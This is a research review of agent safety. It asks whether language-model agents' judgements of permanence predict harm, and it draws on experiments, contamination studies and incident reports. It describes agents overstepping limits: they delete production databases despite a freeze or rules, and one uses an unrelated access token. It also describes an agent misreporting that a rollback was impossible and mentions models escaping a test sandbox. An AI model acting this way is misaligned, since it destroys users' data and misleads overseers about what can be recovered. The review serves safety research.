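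Models also differ in how often they act. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models harmful requests and tools that could carry them out. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden tool call in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74 per cent of its runs. In runs where a model used at least one tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. A model that rarely acts will rarely do permanent damage, even if it doesn't understand which consequences are permanent.

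Comparing cases within one model removes differences between models, but a confusing case could still cause both a bad judgement and a bad action. Paired items help because the two cases in each pair are about equally confusing and differ only in whether someone can undo the action.

### When an error should change the action

Even an agent that always follows its judgement can sometimes be wrong about permanence without doing any harm. Let $p$ be the chance that an effect is permanent, $u$ the chance that it is unwanted, $L$ the loss if it is both, and $c$ the cost of asking someone. The agent should ask first if

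$$p \times u \times L > c.$$

The left side is the expected loss from going ahead. The rule assumes that reversible mistakes cause no loss, that $u$ is the same for permanent and reversible effects, and that the person who is asked knows the answer.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a company's archive. There is a 1 per cent chance that the company still wants it, losing it would cost \$20,000, and asking takes \$2 of an employee's time. The agent should ask if $p$, the probability that the deletion is permanent, is above 2 / (0.01 × 20,000), which is 1 per cent. If the true probability is 90 per cent and the agent believes it is 30 per cent, its estimate is far too low, but it still asks. If it believes the probability is 0.5 per cent, it deletes the archive without asking, which saves \$2 but carries an expected loss of \$180.

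If the archive is worth only \$300, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and an agent with a belief of 30 per cent no longer asks. But the true expected loss is only \$2.70, so the mistake costs an average of 70 cents. An error changes the decision when the threshold lies between the belief and the truth, and the size of the resulting loss depends on the stakes. The Brier score does not account for the threshold or the stakes, so it could be a poor predictor of harm even for an agent that always acts on its judgements.

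There are reasons to ask more often than this rule requires. The rule leaves out quasi-option value, though one could add it to $L$. *Metis AI* (2026), drawing on Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment, argues that this value calls for a much higher threshold for acting. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an agent must check or ask about any unsettled assumption, however unlikely it is to be wrong. This standard would make an agent depend less on estimating $p$ correctly.

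### Judging that an action is forbidden and still preferring it

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a model's judgement affects its actions. It tested three open models on scenarios from a simulated workplace, each with a task, some facts and a set of tools. In one prompt, the model had to judge a proposed action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In another, with the same facts, it had to choose its next action. In the main scenarios, the proposed action was possible but broke the workplace's rules, for example because it lacked an approval.

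The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the forbidden action with the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives, and called the result the model's preference. They didn't let the models carry out any actions. In 60 test scenarios, all three models sometimes correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the forbidden action, and Gemma did so every time.

One possible explanation is that the model loses track of the rule by the time it chooses. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They trained a probe to separate forbidden actions from permitted ones using the numbers from just before each judgement. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to the numbers from just before each choice of action. They had removed giveaway words such as BLOCK from the prompts, and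 they tested the probe on kinds of rules that were not in its training data.

The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random forbidden case above a random permitted one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.76 and 0.88, so the model still had much of the information when it chose. These are the best scores from any layer of each model, so they are somewhat inflated.

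The information might be present without affecting the choice, so Chen and colleagues worked out which change to the model's internal numbers would push its judgement towards BLOCK, and made that change just before the model chose an action. For comparison, they made an equally large change designed to push the model directly away from the forbidden action. The last column of the table gives the first change's effect on the model's preference as a percentage of the second's.

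| Model | Judged BLOCK but preferred the action, out of 60 | Best probe AUROC before acting | Effect of the judgement push, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.875 | 2.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 60 | 0.840 | 3.6, in the wrong direction |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 35 | 0.756 | 1.0 |

At every strength tested, the judgement push had less than 11 per cent of the effect of the direct push.

The push came from a different prompt and might not work outside it, so the researchers put both steps into one text, with the safety judgement on a line before the request for the final action. They pushed the model strongly towards BLOCK at the judgement line and kept the written verdict as BLOCK throughout. This had no detectably larger effect on the later action than a random push did.

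The written verdict had a large effect. Changing it from ALLOW to BLOCK in the prompt reduced preference for the forbidden action in all three models, by more than the direct push had in the earlier experiment. In another test, the researchers replaced the internal numbers at the judgement line with those from a matching scenario with the opposite rule. This changed Mistral's written verdict in 10 of 120 attempts, and its preference moved considerably in those ten and hardly at all in the others. A developer might therefore do better to have an agent write down its judgement before it acts than to train it to judge more accurately without writing its judgement down.

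These results concern policy violations, not permanence. A policy can forbid an easily reversed edit and allow a permanent deletion. BLOCK is also a verdict about what to do, whereas an agent that judges an action permanent still has to weigh that against what the user wants. If a verdict has so little influence on the action, a permanence judgement may well have less, but someone would have to measure it. The three models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers scored preferences between listed options rather than the behaviour of a working agent.

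### Agents that report a problem and go ahead

Zhao and colleagues had agents carry out actions in a simulation. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel someone's flight reservation, and the search results would list one matching reservation but give the total as two. Of 36 older agents, 23 acted in more than half of their runs. When the researchers asked separately about the second record, most of the agents could report it, but most of those agents still acted in at least a quarter of their runs.

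The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always looked up the second record and then never acted. More reasoning made an older model, gpt-oss-120b, behave similarly. At high effort it opened the second record in over 90 per cent of runs, up from under 10 per cent at low effort, and acted in under 5 per cent. The weak link between knowing and acting may therefore be partly due to older models and low reasoning effort. The agents could report how many records matched, not whether a cancellation was permanent, so the study doesn't connect permanence judgements to actions.

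*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) measured judgements and actions on the same cases. Agents had to answer questions using a search tool that returned useless results. When asked about the results through a separate channel, every model called them useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The sensible response was to stop searching and answer. But after five results in a row that they had judged useless, most models did so on at most 0.4 per cent of questions, and Qwen3-32B on 6 per cent. A rule that forced the agents to act on these judgements changed their behaviour, so the judgements were good enough to use. However, a wasted search is easy to recover from, and agents might act on their judgements more often when more is at stake.

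Cartagena and Teixeira looked for runs in which a model refused a request in its text and also made the forbidden tool call. Even with instructions that stressed safety, this happened 219 times across the six models, or in about 5 per cent of runs. An exploratory analysis of Claude's failures found that its reasoning had usually identified the attempt to manipulate it before it made the call. In other cases the order is less clear, because the researchers scored the refusal in the model's final message, after all the tool calls. A model may have looked up the data before reaching the judgement that it shouldn't help. A judgement reached after a permanent action can't undo it, but the study labelled calls only as forbidden or allowed, not as permanent or reversible.

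Some evidence points the other way. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work by Kumaran in which a model answered a question, stated its confidence, and later decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma models, changing the internal activity linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) interprets stated confidence more as a decision about commitment than as evidence about the answer. Similarly, a model that says "this can probably be undone" may partly be expressing an inclination to go ahead, so its answer could predict its action without reflecting any knowledge of whether the action can be undone.

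### The belief–action gap

An agent can do harm because it has a wrong belief or because it acts against a correct one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, define a measure that separates these. If $b$ is the agent's belief about the state of the world, $a$ the action it takes and $V$ the value of an action's result, then the belief–action gap is

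$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[V(a')] - \mathbb{E}_b[V(a)].$$

It is the value the agent gives up, by the standard of its own belief, when it doesn't take the best available action.

In the example of the \$20,000 archive, a permanent deletion has an expected loss of \$200. An agent that believes the deletion has a 30 per cent chance of being permanent expects to lose \$60 by going ahead and \$2 by asking, so its gap is \$58 if it goes ahead. An agent that believes the chance is 0.5 per cent expects to lose only \$1 by going ahead, which is less than the \$2 it would lose by asking, so its gap is zero. This second agent also makes a costly mistake, but it does so because its belief is wrong, and teaching it about backups would help. The first agent already knows enough to ask.

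Okcu and colleagues add the value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would gain by learning the true state before it chose. For the agent that sees a 30 per cent chance that the deletion is permanent, this is \$1.40. If it knew the true state, it would pay \$2 to ask only in the 30 per cent of cases where the deletion was permanent, which would reduce its average cost from \$2 to \$0.60. The gap and the value of perfect information add up to the agent's total expected regret, here \$59.40.

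The researchers measured these quantities in a small maze where gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate its beliefs and inferred its values from the moves it chose. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. But the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning than before, so more accurate beliefs about the maze don't seem to explain the improvement.

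The inferred values are a weak point in this comparison. With four possible moves, they predicted only 29 per cent of the model's choices before reasoning and 45 per cent after. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two averages are not on the same scale.

Other results don't depend on the inferred values. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it. The researchers also checked 682 points at which the model's preferred move changed during reasoning. At least one of its reported beliefs about the maze switched between correct and incorrect at only 14 of these points.

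As in the study by Chen and colleagues, written text influenced the model's choice far more than edits to its internal activity. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second choice was the right move. The model then changed its preferred move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. When they edited the internal activity by adding a direction associated with another move, the model chose that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as with a random direction.

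The maze has no harmful permanent moves. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and can try again, so the task doesn't reward extra care before an irreversible move.

### What probes can and can't find

If a model's answers don't govern its actions, its internal activity may be a better guide to the information it has learned. Several studies have concluded that models contain more information than their answers show, but others suggest that the difference is usually small.

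Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used fifty labelled questions to find how a small model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers, then used that difference to choose answers to new questions. On factual tests, this was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than picking the answer the model assigned the highest probability. The comparison favoured their method, because it had learned from labelled examples and the model's own output had none. What the method learned from factual questions also did not carry over to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A method that learned to judge permanence from examples of deleted files might likewise fail on missed legal deadlines.

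Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how a model can seem to contain information that its answers don't reveal. They asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered YES every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers also favoured YES less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, and that difference alone gave an AUROC of 0.89.

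The model's cutoff between YES and NO was in the wrong place. Moving it, which requires no access to the model's internal activity, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In a larger model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to 0.008. A model that calls every deletion reversible could have the same fault. A developer could test for it by checking whether the model assigns a lower probability to "reversible" when there is no backup.

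Output probabilities may also be more informative than the percentage a model states. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the probability that a model gave to its own answer being correct detected failures with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe and 0.50 to 0.59 for the model's stated percentage. A study of permanence judgements that recorded only stated percentages might therefore underestimate the model's knowledge. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did find that adding a probe of internal activity to output information improved AUROC, but only by 0.002 to 0.06.

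*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect little from a probe of permanence. A model that is about to refuse a question must represent that decision somewhere, because its own activity produces the refusal, but it need not represent whether its answer is correct, which depends on the world. Whether a file has a backup also depends on the world, so a probe can find the answer only if the model has inferred it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, add that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its output is true. A probe might therefore detect a familiar association between deletion and permanence even when the file can be recovered from a bin.

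Models may not work out such facts until someone asks. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then asked what one box contained. Probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, against about 50 per cent for guessing. But they identified which of the boxes held a given object less than 30 per cent of the time. Apparently, the model kept no running record of all the boxes and instead gathered the facts about one box once the question specified it.

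Tang and colleagues also found that when an object was removed from a box, the models marked its name for suppression everywhere, not just in that box. They used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, which the models then made. Models can learn to track changes more systematically. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), probes of the models' internal activity could identify the final order of three items after a long series of shuffles. Every shuffle can be undone, though, so the task doesn't require a model to detect when a state can no longer be recovered.

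If agents also combine facts only when a question calls for them, an agent tidying a disk may never connect a deletion with a backup that failed twenty steps earlier. If asked whether the deletion is permanent, it might make that connection for the first time and answer correctly. This would be one way an agent could judge permanence well and still take harmful actions.

### The nearest probes to permanence

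None of the published probes seems to target permanence itself. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), a probe detected whether a request needs an action that changes the outside world. On 220 deceptively worded requests, it was 18 percentage points more accurate than a program based only on which words appeared. But such actions include both sending an email, which is hard to take back, and dimming a screen, which is easy to undo. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) mentions a probe by Tatsat and Shater for how risky a tool is, and *PRISM* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model is about to make an unsafe tool call. Risk and safety depend on how severe a consequence is as well as on whether it can be undone.

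Research on when agents need tools has separated judgement from action more clearly. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a model needed a tool and another to detect whether it was about to use one. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the model's late layers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a probe's output to write the opening of the model's response, which balanced accuracy and tool use better than prompting did. Researchers could try the same method with a probe for permanence, if one can be trained.

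### A study that would settle the question

Testing the prediction would require permanence judgements and harmful actions from the same cases. Researchers could build pairs of tasks in which an agent is about to delete something, with a working backup in one task and a broken one in the other. They would set the stakes so that a wrong belief about the backup should change whether the agent asks first. They would establish the correct answer by carrying out each deletion and trying to undo it with the means available. Waghmare and Sufi's classes could be a starting point for choosing the actions, but people disagree about them too often for the labels to serve as the correct answers.

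The researchers would copy each rollout just before the deletion. One copy would continue undisturbed, to show what the agent does. In another, they would ask how likely the deletion is to be permanent and record both the stated percentage and the output probabilities. Using a separate copy keeps the question from making the agent more careful.

For the permanent deletions, let $h_{mj}$ be the chance that model $m$ goes ahead without asking in case $j$. Let $e_{mj}$ be 1 if the model's judgement falls on the wrong side of the ask-first threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers could then fit

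$$\log \frac{h_{mj}}{1 - h_{mj}} = a_m + s_j + b\,e_{mj}.$$

Here $a_m$ adjusts for how readily each model acts, and $s_j$ for how strongly each case prompts models to act. If $b$ is clearly above zero, models do more harm in the cases they misjudge, even after both adjustments. The reversible deletions would help identify agents that ask about everything.

A positive $b$ still wouldn't prove that the misjudgements caused the harm. To test this, the researchers could add a true sentence, such as "The backup of this folder is broken", to a random selection of further copies, and an equally alarming but irrelevant sentence to others. If the true sentence prevents harm mainly where the agent had misjudged the case, better judgement would make agents safer. If it prevents harm just as well where the agent had already judged correctly, the agent needed a reminder, or a rule that makes it stop.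 Waghmare and Sufi describe such a rule, which by default requires approval before any action in the three least recoverable of their five classes, however the model judges it.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose an agent misjudges one case in ten, and does harm in 10 per cent of the cases it misjudges and 5 per cent of the others. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 3,000 rollouts, and more if they ran the same cases repeatedly. The cases would also have to be hard enough for current models to get some of them wrong, because if an agent never did harm, the study could not test whether its judgements predict harm.

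## Incidents in which deployed agents destroyed data

Deployed agents have deleted data that people relied on. Some reports include what the agent wrote about whether the data could be recovered, which makes them rare examples of permanence judgements outside a test. Most of those statements came after the deletion, so they are weak evidence of what the agent believed before it acted. Early coverage is also often wrong, and in three of the five cases below it exaggerated the loss or named the wrong culprit.

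### A rollback that Replit's agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

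Lemkin's screenshots in heise's *Artificial intelligence* show the agent explaining afterwards that it had run a command called db:push because the database "appeared empty". Commands with that name usually change a database's structure to match the project's code, which can destroy data. Analytics India Magazine adds that the agent had assumed the push would be safe. If that is true, the agent was wrong about whether the database held anything to lose, not about whether a deletion can be undone.

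The agent then wrongly claimed that the deletion was permanent. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and said it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said that customers had a one-click restore, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. If "impossible" is scored as a probability of zero, the agent's prediction gets the worst possible Brier score. Analytics India Magazine repeated the agent's claim, reporting that nobody could reverse the deletion.

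The agent may have made the answer up, or it may not have known about the feature. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes" but affects the development environment. The deleted database was a live production database. Most developers keep development and production databases separate, but Replit began doing so automatically only after this incident. An agent that assumed they were separate could have concluded that the rollback didn't cover live data.

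Overestimating permanence makes an agent more careful before it acts, but can cause a loss if the agent then tells a user that recoverable data is gone. According to Replit's current guide, *Data recovery*, customers on one plan can restore a production database from the past seven days of its history. If a customer on that plan believed a similar claim today and didn't try to restore her database for a week, she could lose data that she might have recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

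### PocketOS and its missing backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, when it only supplied the model.

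In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane reports that the agent found mismatched login details and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command, volumeDelete. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The volume contained the production database and its backups. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old.

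When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible".

Crane could not recover the database himself, but Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster and recovered it, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Someone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's command took effect at once.

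Reports differ on how much data was recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says that a three-month gap remained. That fits Crane's first account, which he wrote while the company was running on the old backup. In a later post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, he wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Railway says the customer has all of its data. Railway has an interest in saying so, but full recovery is more likely. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the recovery took two days.

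Recovering the database did not undo the disruption its loss had caused. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

### A live database used as a disposable one

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on a developer's Reddit post, describes how the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website in July 2026. The agent's job was to rework some comparison pages, and it had permission to run commands and fix database problems on its own.

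The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing databases, and ran "migrate diff", a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the project's recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared completely because the recorded changes were out of date and didn't include them.

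Within minutes, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and re-enter its content.

Antipov writes in the headline that the model confused the live environment with a test one. That may be right, but the command is equally consistent with the agent knowing that the database was live and not knowing that Prisma empties whatever database it is given as the shadow database. The word "diff" suggests a harmless comparison. In the second case, the agent misunderstood what the command does and may never have considered whether anyone could undo it. Anything the agent wrote just before running the command might show which explanation is right.

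### A deleted post and a mistaken report

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had allegedly deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The evidence was a developer's Reddit post that had already been deleted, and it is too weak to show what the agent believed or how much of the work was permanently lost.

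The best-known case of the following month was probably not caused by an agent. On 14 October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The newspaper did not name its sources (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown that day but knew nothing about an AI agent (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

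TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed. TV4 is not neutral, but a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources, so the case shouldn't count as evidence about agents.

The incident shows how people can partly compensate for a permanent loss. Nobody could restore the edited episodes, but the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. This takes a great deal of work and has delayed the premiere from November to 2027.

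### What an agent's apology is worth

Much of what the public knows about the agents' beliefs comes from explanations they wrote after the deletions, when their context already included the outcome and the user's complaints. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked Replit's agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, so his question already included most of what the agent then confessed.

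The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". People often give panic as an excuse, and a model trained on their writing can produce the same excuse whatever led to its action. The agent also made a false claim about the rollback, a feature of the service it was running on, so its account of its own earlier reasoning may be wrong as well. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* similarly warns about details that come from the chatbot in the PocketOS case.

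Investigators can check parts of an explanation. For example, Crane published the command that deleted the volume, and a full log could show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first. But a log of commands doesn't show what the agent expected the commands to do. Investigators could get better evidence by restoring copies of the agent to the moment before the deletion and asking them which environment the volume belonged to, though the question might influence the answer.

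The people involved have their own interests. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, admits faults in the company's service but also promotes its tools for agents.

### Sorting the cases by cause

An agent might destroy data because it misjudges whether an action can be undone, mistakes the target, or ignores something it correctly believes. Missing backups explain why the data can't be recovered, but not why the agent made the mistake. The table leaves out the Claude Code report and the television edit.

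| Case | Possible mistake about the target | Judgement of permanence | Instruction ignored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Thought the database was empty | Called recovery impossible, wrongly | A freeze on all changes | The rollback worked |
| PocketOS | Guessed that only staging would be affected | Called the action irreversible, which was true for Crane but not for Railway | A rule against destructive commands | Probably full, after two days |
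| Claude Opus 5 | May have taken the live database for a disposable one | Not known | None reported | Partial |

No agent in these incidents clearly deleted data because it wrongly thought the deletion was reversible. Only Replit's agent was definitely mistaken about permanence, and its mistake came too late to have caused the deletion. A mistake about the target is the most plausible cause in the PocketOS case and a possible one in the other two, but the evidence for Replit and PocketOS is mostly the agents' own apologies.

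The Replit and PocketOS agents could also recite the instructions they had broken, much like the models that judged an action forbidden and still preferred it. This doesn't show that they correctly believed their actions were permanent and acted anyway. The freeze that the Replit agent broke forbade reversible changes as well as permanent ones. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted was about commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, so it did not strictly cover storage volumes.

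The PocketOS agent may have known that deleting a volume was irreversible and done it anyway because it thought the volume was disposable. If so, asking it "Is deleting a volume permanent?" would not have exposed the mistake. In the rule for when to ask first, $p \times u \times L > c$, the agent would have estimated $p$ reasonably but misjudged $u$, the chance that the deletion was unwanted, and $L$, the size of the loss.

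Suppose losing the production volume would cost \$100,000, losing the staging volume would cost nothing, and asking Crane takes \$2 of his time. If the deletion is permanent, the agent should ask unless the chance that it has the production volume is below

$$\frac{2}{100{,}000} = 0.00002,$$

or one in 50,000. A guess is nowhere near that reliable. The agent should have asked or checked even if it was 99.9 per cent sure that only staging would be affected.

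Backups determined how much of the damage in each incident was permanent. The agent deleted the volume that held Crane's ordinary backups, so he could not restore from them. An agent judging whether a deletion is permanent has to find out whether backups exist, where they are stored, and whether they would survive the deletion.

Both companies responded with changes that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Railway now delays every volume deletion by 48 hours, including those made by the command the agent used. Masad said Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and add a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. Crane wants providers to require confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. These measures could prevent permanent losses even if agents got no better at recognising them.

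### Why incident counts are not rates

Nobody has published a count of the runs in which agents handled data safely, so reported incidents can't show how often agents destroy it. Suppose one agent causes 10 deletions in 10 million runs and another causes 5 in a million. The second appears in half as many news stories but is five times as likely to delete something on any given run.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gives a larger count. The company's researchers analysed more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases in which agents had damaged organisations, 188 of them with no outside attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting a product called Agent Guardian. The 188 cases show that such damage happens repeatedly, but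 they are not a count of permanent losses, and there is no total number of runs from which to calculate a rate.

People also tend to report dramatic outcomes. An agent that notices a broken backup and stops to ask doesn't make the news, and neither does a deletion that someone reverses a minute later. Losses that look permanent at first are therefore more likely to become known, even if the data turns out to be recoverable, as it did for Lemkin and apparently for Crane.

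Incident databases may never record that deleted data was recovered. The AI Incident Database files *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) under an incident whose title still refers to "Loss of Production Data". The AI-generated summary of OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes significant data loss and the deletion of all backups. Anyone who counted permanent losses from these descriptions would probably include both incidents, even though the data was recovered.

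False reports can also be counted as incidents. In the text of *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, Prada (2026) stated as fact that AI had deleted the season, even though the subheading gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup. A program that collected incidents from the text alone could easily have included the show.

Surveys avoid some of the bias towards dramatic cases. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, 53 per cent of organisations said that an AI agent had exceeded its intended permissions. This figure doesn't show how often agents do so, because an organisation with one such event in a million runs counts the same as one with an event every day. It may also include events in which the agent neither deleted anything nor did anything permanent.

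## Building a test that models have not already seen

Researchers can't tell from incident reports how well models judge permanence, so they need a test designed for the purpose. The questions would have to be new to the models, which is hard to ensure for this subject. Broken eggs, spilt milk and toothpaste out of the tube are stock examples of permanent consequences and are very common in training text, so a model can correctly answer whether anyone can unscramble an egg just by repeating a saying.

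### How test questions reach the training data

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, and the model's score then partly measures memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common causes. Developers collect web pages that contain a published test's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also train a model further on similar questions, or deliberately include the test to raise the score. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy new tests to other sites and datasets so quickly that a developer who wants to exclude a test may not be able to.

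Some models have memorised most of the questions in a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test and their correct answers, none of which were in its prompt. It recited 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 96 per cent of a well-known programming test. Marking every recited question wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them, but a model that recites nothing may still have learned from the questions.

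Rewording a known question does little to make it new to a model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in one programming test and for 76 per cent of the problems in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

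They then trained several models on data that included reworded puzzles at about the rate they had estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on unseen puzzles from the same test. Across their experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to similar tests. The models had apparently learned patterns specific to one test rather than how to reason better, although one of the comparison tests was so hard for Olmo 3 that it might not have shown an improvement. Scores on a permanence test full of smashed plates and burnt letters could probably rise in the same way, without any improvement in reasoning.

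*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which an answer can reach a model. The examples in the table apply these routes to permanence.

| Route | Example for a permanence test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the question itself | Someone posts the question on a forum | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative: the material behind the question | The model has read the court judgment that the question describes | Write questions that combine several sources |
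| Temporal: the outcome | The model has read that PocketOS got its database back | Use events from after the training data ends |
| Distributional: the pattern | The model has seen many questions in which the deleted thing is gone for good | Change the details, or generate new questions |
| Acquired: the answer, found during the test | A file in the agent's workspace lists which backups work | Isolate the agent and read its logs |

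Keeping the questions private closes only the first route. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases that Lopez and colleagues used, for example, would be exposed to the second even if nobody had published the test. The last route mainly concerns agents, and isolating them may not close it. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their sandbox and broke into other organisations' systems.

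### Four ways to find the right answer

New questions also need correct answers. The most direct way to find out whether someone can undo an action is to carry it out and then try to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a handful of software actions in Git, the small database program SQLite and three web browsers, using made-up files and databases.

| Action | Attempted undo | Worked when | Failed when |
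|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Restore a saved copy | Nobody had edited the file since | A colleague had edited it, and lost the edit |
| Saving changes in Git (a commit) | Git's "soft reset" | It was an ordinary commit | A merge was pending, and its record disappeared; or a colleague had committed since, and the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead |
| Creating a database table | Delete the table | It was a plain table with no new rows | The table numbered its rows automatically, and left a trace; or a colleague had added a row, and lost it |
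| Closing a browser tab with unsaved text | Reopen the closed tab | The text was in a plain box in Chromium or Firefox | The text was in a plain box in Safari, or in a rich-text editor in any of the three |

Safari was tested by a different procedure, so the browser may not explain the difference. Even so, "closing a tab" has no single right label, because whether the tab could be recovered depended on what kind of box the text was in and whether the page had saved the text.

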